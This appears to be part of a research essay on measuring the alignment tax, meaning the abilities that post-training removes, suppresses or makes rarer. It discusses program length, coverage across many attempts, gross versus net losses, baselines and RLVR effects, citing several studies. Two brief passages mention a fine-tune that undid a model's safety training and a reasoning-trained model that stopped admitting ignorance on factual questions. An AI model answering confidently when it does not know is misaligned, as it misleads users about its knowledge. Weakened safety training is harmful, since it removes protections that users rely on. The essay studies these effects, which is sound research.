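Program length is a poor measure of lost coverage because it doesn't account for running time. When a solution becomes a hundred times rarer, a user needs about a hundred times as many attempts to find it. But on a coding task that comes with tests, a program can sample answers until one passes, and raising its limit on attempts barely makes it longer. The loss in bits is therefore close to zero.

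The two prices are related when no checker is available. A program can then pick out a particular answer by storing enough information to identify it among all the answers the model might give. For an answer with probability p, this takes about

log₂(1 / p) bits

Identifying a correct solution takes 6.6 bits when 1% of the model's samples are correct and 13.3 bits when 0.01% are. Making correct solutions a hundred times rarer therefore adds less than one byte per problem, but it multiplies the expected number of samples by a hundred. Anyone who claims that an ability is easy to recover should report both the length of the program and the number of samples it draws.

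The measure also fails on puzzles that are easy to solve without a language model. In Countdown, for example, a short program can try every combination of the numbers. That program is enough whatever training has done to the model, so the measure can't detect a loss. The restated hypothesis excludes such tasks by requiring that a task be complex without a model, and any study of losses would need the same restriction.

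Measuring variety requires scoring several texts together. On GSM8K, each problem gets one answer and one mark, so a model that always writes the same solution loses nothing. But the definition allows an answer to be any text, including a list, so the task could be to write 16 stories, scored by the number of good ones that differ from one another. A prompt that asks for several different stories at once is then a short program for this task. Springer and colleagues found that such prompts narrow the gap between tuned and base models without closing it, so a sentence can recover part of the variety, but recovering the rest takes more.

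Dierking and colleagues offer another score for sets of answers. They let a developer choose a target, such as an even split between two reasonable views, and penalise the model during training when the views it expresses drift from that target. For a single prompt, they show that the best possible model gives each view a share proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α

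where α rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose ordinary RLHF would express one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the favoured view still appears 91% of the time. With α at 0.9, it appears 61% of the time. A moderate penalty therefore does little against a strong preference.

Dierking and colleagues compare the target with the model's pooled answers to many prompts, because estimating the share of each view for every prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on questions about work and the other on questions about travel. In two preliminary tests, training with this penalty moved the mix of views closer to the target, and the model still learned to favour the rewarded side on a different value. The penalty can only prevent a loss during training, so it doesn't help someone who has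 only the finished model.

### An ability that nearly vanished and came back

The largest recovery comes from the one-sided training experiment by Dierking and colleagues. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained separate copies of each model towards each side of six cultural values, such as comfort with uncertainty. They held out about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

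The test of whether a model could still follow instructions was strict. The researchers described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other side. A question counted only if the model chose correctly both times. They tested recognition in the same way, by asking which action matched each description. For Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 trained copies, the results on held-out questions were, in percent:

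| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side when given no instruction | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Followed both sides when told to | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognised both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

Most of the loss came quickly, and the rate of following both sides had fallen to 27% after 48 updates. The recovery came from recognition questions alone, none of which included an instruction to take a side. Recovery was similar on work and family questions, at 94% and 93%.

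The starting rate of 88% confirms that this behaviour was common, so under the compromise it should survive. However, the table doesn't directly compare these results with a base model, because at least one of the three models in the study, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been through commercial post-training.

A model can also score near zero while still understanding the other side. If it picks the trained action whatever the instruction, it fails every question, because each question requires it to get both directions right. Dierking and colleagues treat failures on the recognition test as a sign that the model can't tell which answer is wanted, but a strong habit of choosing one kind of action would also produce those failures.

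Their free-text results suggest that habit played a large part. They removed the two actions and asked the models to respond in their own words, and a judge model rated each response from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expressed the requested side and 4 was neutral. When told to take the side opposed by training, the fully trained models averaged 5.1, down from 6.3 for the starting model, so they still argued for a side they almost never chose from a list. Deleting the answer options is a very small intervention, so much of the loss was suppression by any standard.

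Their DPO experiments show that the new default didn't require the loss. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with several strengths of pressure, and at every strength the model learned to choose the trained side almost always. With the weakest pressure, it still followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions, but with the strongest it did so on fewer than 25%. A developer could have used weak pressure to get nearly the same default and keep most of the flexibility, as one would expect from the selection claim.

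The evidence for recovery has several weaknesses, most of which Dierking and colleagues report themselves. The recognition and instruction prompts are worded alike, so training on one may have carried over to the other. They ran each condition only once. They counted whichever letter, A or B, got more probability as the model's choice, but after recognition training 7 of the 12 models put less than 20% of their probability on either letter. The average recovery in the other five was still 95%. One model also lost its trained default, choosing that side only 35% of the time.

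Recognition training is quite small as a program. It used 219 to 254 questions for each value, and the correct answers add only about one bit per question, because they all follow from knowing which action belongs to which side. The text of the questions would take up many more bits. This is still much more than the starting model needed, which was only the instruction. But the researchers used the same instructions throughout and didn't search for better ones, so a well-chosen prompt might restore the ability with a shorter program.

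### Restoring or reteaching

Retraining can bring back an ability either by making something that survived in the weights usable again or by teaching the ability from scratch. Only the first shows that the model had retained anything.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether retraining recovers forgotten facts or teaches them again. They retrained their model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others, which it could get right only if they had survived in the model.

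Measuring program length leads to the same result. Suppose each of 1,000 lost facts has 1,000 equally plausible answers. Writing out the correct answers takes about 10 bits each, or about 10,000 bits in all. If a 2,000-bit program makes the model give every answer correctly, at least about 8,000 bits must have come from the weights. A 10,000-bit program would not show that any of the information came from the weights, since the program could contain all the answers.

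Raghavendra and colleagues provide an accidental example. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data supposedly ended. The base model got 8 of the direct questions right, and a copy they had fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps got 32. They describe both scores as poor and move on to teaching the model the new facts. But the fine-tuning data contained nothing about those events, so the fine-tuned model either guessed well or had seen some of them in pretraining.

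A repair can also seem to restore a lost behaviour when it supplies that behaviour itself. Chen and colleagues took an aligned model whose safety training had been undone by further fine-tuning and attached their adjusted last layer, which they had trained to imitate an aligned model. This recovered 88% of the effect of alignment. Because the new layer brought the safe behaviour with it, the result doesn't show whether any safety training had survived in the rest of the model.

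Testing on held-out items is much less conclusive for skills than for facts, because good teaching would also produce success on new problems. Anyone who learns long division from 50 examples can do the 51st. Dierking and colleagues' models did well on questions about work and family that they hadn't practised, but matching an action to a description is a general skill, and recognition training might have taught it from scratch.

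Their own replication suggests that some teaching did take place. They repeated the experiment with survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The model had to answer as each group would:

| Followed both sides when told to (%) | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
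| Political questions | 46 | 31 | 66 |
| Religious questions | 42 | 32 | 78 |

The models ended up well above where they had started. The religious set had only 50 test questions, but the political one had 374. Restoring a lost ability can't by itself take a model past its original level, so recognition training must have taught it something or brought out an ability it hadn't shown before. The same may be true to a lesser extent of the everyday decisions, where both scores also finished above where they started.

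A better test for skills would give identical training to a comparable model that never had the ability. If the post-trained model recovers after 20 examples and the comparison model needs 2,000, most of the skill had survived. With program lengths, the retained share would be

[C(never had it) − C(post-trained)] / [C(never had it) − C(base)]

If the three programs were 1,000,000, 50,000 and 5,000 bits long, the post-trained model would have retained about 95% of the information, even though a user would need a program ten times as long to access it. Dierking and colleagues had a suitable skill and a quick way of retraining it, but they report no such comparison. The right comparison model is hard to find because almost every large language model has learned something about almost every common skill.

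## How each reading changes the measured alignment tax

Researchers usually report the alignment tax as one number, the unaligned model's score minus the aligned model's. But the size of the tax depends on whether post-training removed the missing abilities, suppressed them, or only made rare successes rarer. It also depends on which model is the baseline and on who can no longer use the missing abilities.

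### One pair of models, several taxes

In an invented example, a base model solves 60 of 100 problems with one attempt at each, and 90 within 256 attempts. After post-training, it solves 75 with one attempt and 84 within 256. The tuned model fails on nine of the base model's 90 problems but solves three that the base model didn't. After brief retraining, it solves seven of those nine.

A developer who compares single-attempt scores will find no tax, because the score rose by 15. Comparing coverage gives a tax of six problems. The three readings of the evidence give different answers again:

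| If post-training | The tax is |
|---|---|
| removed the lost abilities | 9 problems |
| suppressed them | 2 problems, plus the cost of the retraining |
| lost only low-probability behaviour | near 0 for one attempt, rising to about 9 for 256 |

Someone who charges all nine problems has to explain why seven came back so easily, perhaps by arguing that the retraining taught them afresh.

On the suppression reading, the alignment tax includes any performance lost in retraining as well as the computing time. If the retrained model's single-attempt score drops from 75 to 70, those five points count toward the tax. The two problems that retraining didn't recover also count until someone finds a way to recover them.

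For the last row, suppose the base model solved each of the nine problems on 2% of attempts and the tuned model never does. The expected number of these problems that a user misses out on after k attempts is

9 × (1 − 0.98^k)

The expected loss on the nine problems is 0.2 correct answers with one attempt per problem, 1.6 with ten, 5.7 with 50 and 8.9 with 256. Someone who asks once gets 15 more correct answers overall from the tuned model. If the tuned model can still solve the nine problems but needs a hundred times as many attempts as the base model, the tax is the extra sampling.

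### What a net figure hides

The coverage tax of six combines nine losses with three gains. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes the net change, in percentage points, as

100 × (G − L) / N

where G is the number of questions gained, L the number lost and N the number tested. Nobody can work backwards from the net change to L. If all we knew was that the two models solved 90 and 84 of the 100 problems, the number lost could be anything from six to 16.

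The difference is large in some real models. Wu and colleagues tested a small Olmo 2 model on 1,547 mathematics questions, with 256 attempts at each. Training reduced the number it could solve from 865 to 844, a net loss of 1.4% of the test. But the trained model could no longer solve 104 of the questions it had solved before, or 12%, while it gained 83 new ones. In another comparison, on part of the general benchmark LiveBench, the two models each solved 12 questions, but only ten were the same.

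Whether gains should cancel losses depends on what the test is for. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that they shouldn't cancel on tests of knowledge, because remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Subtracting losses from gains is easier to defend for a mathematics test, where the problems are a sample meant to measure a general skill. But the net score is still misleading for anyone who needs one of the nine lost problems solved.

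Gross counts have the opposite weakness, because they include losses due to chance. Suppose a model solves each of ten hard problems on 0.3% of attempts. If a researcher draws 256 answers to each problem and then repeats the test on the same model, the model will appear to lose about 2.5 problems and gain about 2.5 others. These chance losses and gains cancel in a net figure but not in a gross one. A researcher can measure this effect by testing the base model twice. As another control, Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment resampled the 33 problems their model had lost alongside 33 similar ones it had kept, and the model solved all of the kept problems again within 64 attempts.

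Multiple-choice tests add lucky guesses. If a model scores a before training and b afterwards on questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost by chance as

[(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b)

The first part is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is its error rate after training. The result is subtracted from the observed losses.

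This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 73.3% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It scores 80%, including 6.7% from lucky guesses. If training changes nothing and the model guesses again, three-quarters of those lucky answers will be wrong, which is 5% of the test. The formula allows for only 1.3%, because it applies the model's overall error rate of 20% to questions on which it is wrong 75% of the time. The other 3.7% would be counted as forgetting, even though the model forgot nothing.

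Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of models and training, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. If their correction removes too few of the losses due to chance, the real losses are even smaller.

The measured alignment tax also depends on whether we count problems or distinct solutions. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the late model still solved 64% of the problems that the early model had solved, but it reproduced only 31% of the early model's distinct solutions. The loss is therefore about a third for someone who needs any valid answer, but about two-thirds for someone who wants a choice of solutions.

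### Whether discarded errors count

Coverage counts only correct answers, so it doesn't penalise a model for dropping wrong ones, whereas measures of output diversity usually do. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a question, four of them correct, and the tuned model gives only three of those four. The measured tax is seven answers if we count every answer and one if we count only correct answers.

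For most uses, the better measure of the alignment tax counts only the diversity lost among correct answers. On the mathematics tests where Karouzos and colleagues attributed 57% to 64% of the lost diversity to correct answers, counting all of it would overstate the loss of valid variety by more than half.

Some errors are worth keeping, however. A teacher writing a multiple-choice test wants plausible mistakes, and a researcher predicting how people will answer a question needs the model to reproduce their misconceptions. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that forgetting should be defined as the loss of learned information, whether or not accuracy falls, and should exclude justified changes of belief. On that definition, a model that stops repeating a popular myth because it has learned the truth has not forgotten anything, but it would have lost information if it could no longer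 say what the myth was. A sensible test would therefore ask the model for the discarded errors directly and count only those it can't produce toward the alignment tax.

### Choosing a baseline

A base model given a plain question often does badly for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A better prompt could therefore provide part of the apparent benefit of training.

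A stronger baseline also makes losses look larger. Suppose a good prompt raises the invented base model's scores from 60 to 70 with one attempt and from 90 to 93 within 256 attempts. The measured single-attempt gain from post-training shrinks from 15 points to five, and the net loss of coverage grows from six problems to nine, although the tuned model hasn't changed. A developer who reports the base model's scores without that prompt makes post-training look better on both measures.

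The test also has to be fair to the tuned model. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few examples to teach them the answer format, but found that some trained models didn't follow it. When the options were numbers, models trained on code reasoning tended to reply with the number instead of the letter the grader expected. An automatic grader can mark such a reply wrong even when the model knows the right answer. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure of forgetting may include knowledge that a model still has but doesn't show.

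Models should also get equal numbers of attempts. According to Tu and colleagues, reports on RLVR often give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or five. They recommend plotting both models' results over the same range of attempts. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. In results from Karouzos and colleagues on the programming test HumanEval, the finished Olmo 3 Think model leads the finished Instruct model by 87.7% to 81.2% with one attempt, but Instruct leads by 98.2% to 95.7% with 16.

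In some studies, the "base" model has already been through post-training. The ProRL models that Wu and colleagues tested started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Comparing them with that model measures the losses from ProRL training but not any earlier losses from learning to imitate R1. This baseline suits a study of what reinforcement learning adds, but it gives only part of the tax relative to the original base model.

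### Who has to do without the ability

A developer who keeps the base model can run it alongside the tuned one. In the invented example, the two models together solve 93 problems, three more than the base model alone, if each gets 256 attempts. The developer has lost nothing except the cost of running a second model. (The base model might also have solved more than 90 if it had received all 512 attempts.)

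A user who can retrain the released model may get it to solve 91 problems, provided the retraining does no other damage. A user who can only prompt it gets 84. The base model solves 90, so the same post-training counts as a gain of three, a gain of one or a loss of six, depending on what each person can do with the model. If the developer also publishes the base weights, users with enough computing power are in the same position as the developer.

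Askell and colleagues provide a real example of the difference. They put their long prompt in front of each input, and they also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they call context distillation. Both versions had a small alignment tax on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A user could avoid the tax by deleting the prompt, but not if they had only the distilled model.

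A developer who sends hard problems to the base model regains the coverage but loses the benefits of post-training, including alignment, on those problems. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

Averaging in earlier weights, as Dang and colleagues did, might avoid this trade-off. But when Harmon and colleagues mixed base weights into three trained models, even a small share made two of them perform worse, one severely. So keeping the old weights guarantees that a developer can return to the old model, but not that averaging will work.

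### How published studies report the tax

The early studies reported net changes in average scores. Askell and colleagues allowed that alignment might help, and headed their results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Their prompt raised the scores of the two largest models on two programming tests. They also found that changing the format of the Lambada test affected scores much more than the prompt did, so a careless choice of format could easily have hidden or exaggerated the tax.

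Ouyang and colleagues tried to lower InstructGPT's alignment tax by mixing some of the original pretraining task, predicting ordinary text, into reinforcement learning. This reduced the losses on every public test where they had found them, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still did worse than GPT-3 in translation and on two tests of reading comprehension. Penalising the model more heavily for departing from its starting point worked less well. We can't tell from average scores whether the mixed training prevented the original losses or offset them with gains on other questions.

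*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) still uses net scores to measure the alignment tax on four benchmarks, and it describes the fall in reasoning ability as slight. That description fits Llama 3.1 8B, whose GSM8K score fell from 57.0% to 54.7% as the researchers raised the alignment setting from 0 to 2, but not Qwen2.5 7B, whose score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, so an average over all four benchmarks would have hidden part of the decline in reasoning.

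*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by reporting many abilities separately. It distinguishes what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions. After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal material, its score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Across seven models, imitation training caused the largest losses, while preference training caused smaller ones and sometimes recovered part of what was lost.

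Their separation of ability from default behaviour helps distinguish suppressed abilities from removed ones, although a standard benchmark prompt isn't necessarily the best prompt for each model. They also report changes relative to the starting score and call any drop of more than 20% catastrophic. Falls from 80 to 60 and from 4 to 3 would both qualify, so readers need the original scores too.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, compares the coverage of a base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model missed, so the team cancelled a longer training run.

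That may have been a reasonable way to save money, but it is weak evidence about the tax. If the base model solved the one lost problem on 1% of attempts, it would fail all 64 attempts in a fresh set about half the time. Ten failures also don't rule out useful gains, because they are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with training making up to about a quarter of such problems solvable. The report acknowledges the small sample and limits its conclusion to the team's own training method.

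These studies make different choices about the baseline and what to count:

| Study | Baseline | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Same model without the prompt | Net change in score |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 | Net change in score |
| *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* | Same model with the alignment setting at zero | Net change in score |
| Harmon and colleagues | Model before each stage, with examples for base models | Losses and gains, adjusted for guessing |
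| Wu and colleagues | Starting model, sometimes already post-trained | Losses and gains over many attempts |
| Thede and colleagues | Released instruction-tuned model | Relative change in each ability |
| *What Broke & Why* | Base model | Problems solved within 64 attempts |

Todd Zhou recommends that developers also publish the number of problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. His own counts are inconsistent, but the recommendation is sound, because this number would let readers calculate both the gross and the net tax. Results for each question would be better still, because readers could check whether the losses were concentrated in one subject.

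### Losses that alignment did not cause

All of this assumes that alignment caused the loss. Much of the evidence about coverage comes from RLVR, which developers often use to make models better at mathematics and code. If a model learns to solve some problems more reliably but can no longer solve nine others, the loss is real for the user, but it came from training meant to improve capability. Counting it as an alignment tax overstates how much capability is lost by making models safe.

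Tu and colleagues distinguish their "RLVR tax" from the "safety tax", which is the loss of mathematics and coding ability that safety training can cause. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a similar term but measures how training a model towards one value shifts its other values, which needn't involve any loss of ability.

Reasoning training can even make a model less aligned. Tu and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters with a version trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning. The number of factual questions left unanswered fell from 2,492 to 63. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted barely changed (17.4% and 17.1%), so the reasoning model had mostly become more willing to answer. If the developers wanted an assistant that admits when it doesn't know, reasoning training made the model less honest in that respect. The result was better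 for DeepSeek's models, where fewer questions went unanswered and accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

If we measure a model after each stage of training, a small loss of diversity at one stage may show only that an earlier stage had already removed most of the diversity. In the Instruct line of Olmo 3 models, preference training accounts for about a third of the total loss, compared with about a sixteenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Think models had lost most of their diversity before preference training began, so there was little left for it to remove.

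Researchers could test this by making three copies of one model and giving one preference training, another RLVR and the third both. Suppose that, in the invented example, the preference-trained copy can no longer solve five of the nine problems, the RLVR copy loses six and the copy with both loses all nine. Either kind of training alone is then enough to make the model fail two of the problems. The alignment tax is five problems if we compare the preference-trained copy with the original model, but three if we compare the copy that had both kinds of training with the RLVR copy. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who has already decided to use RLVR and is considering whether to align the model as well.
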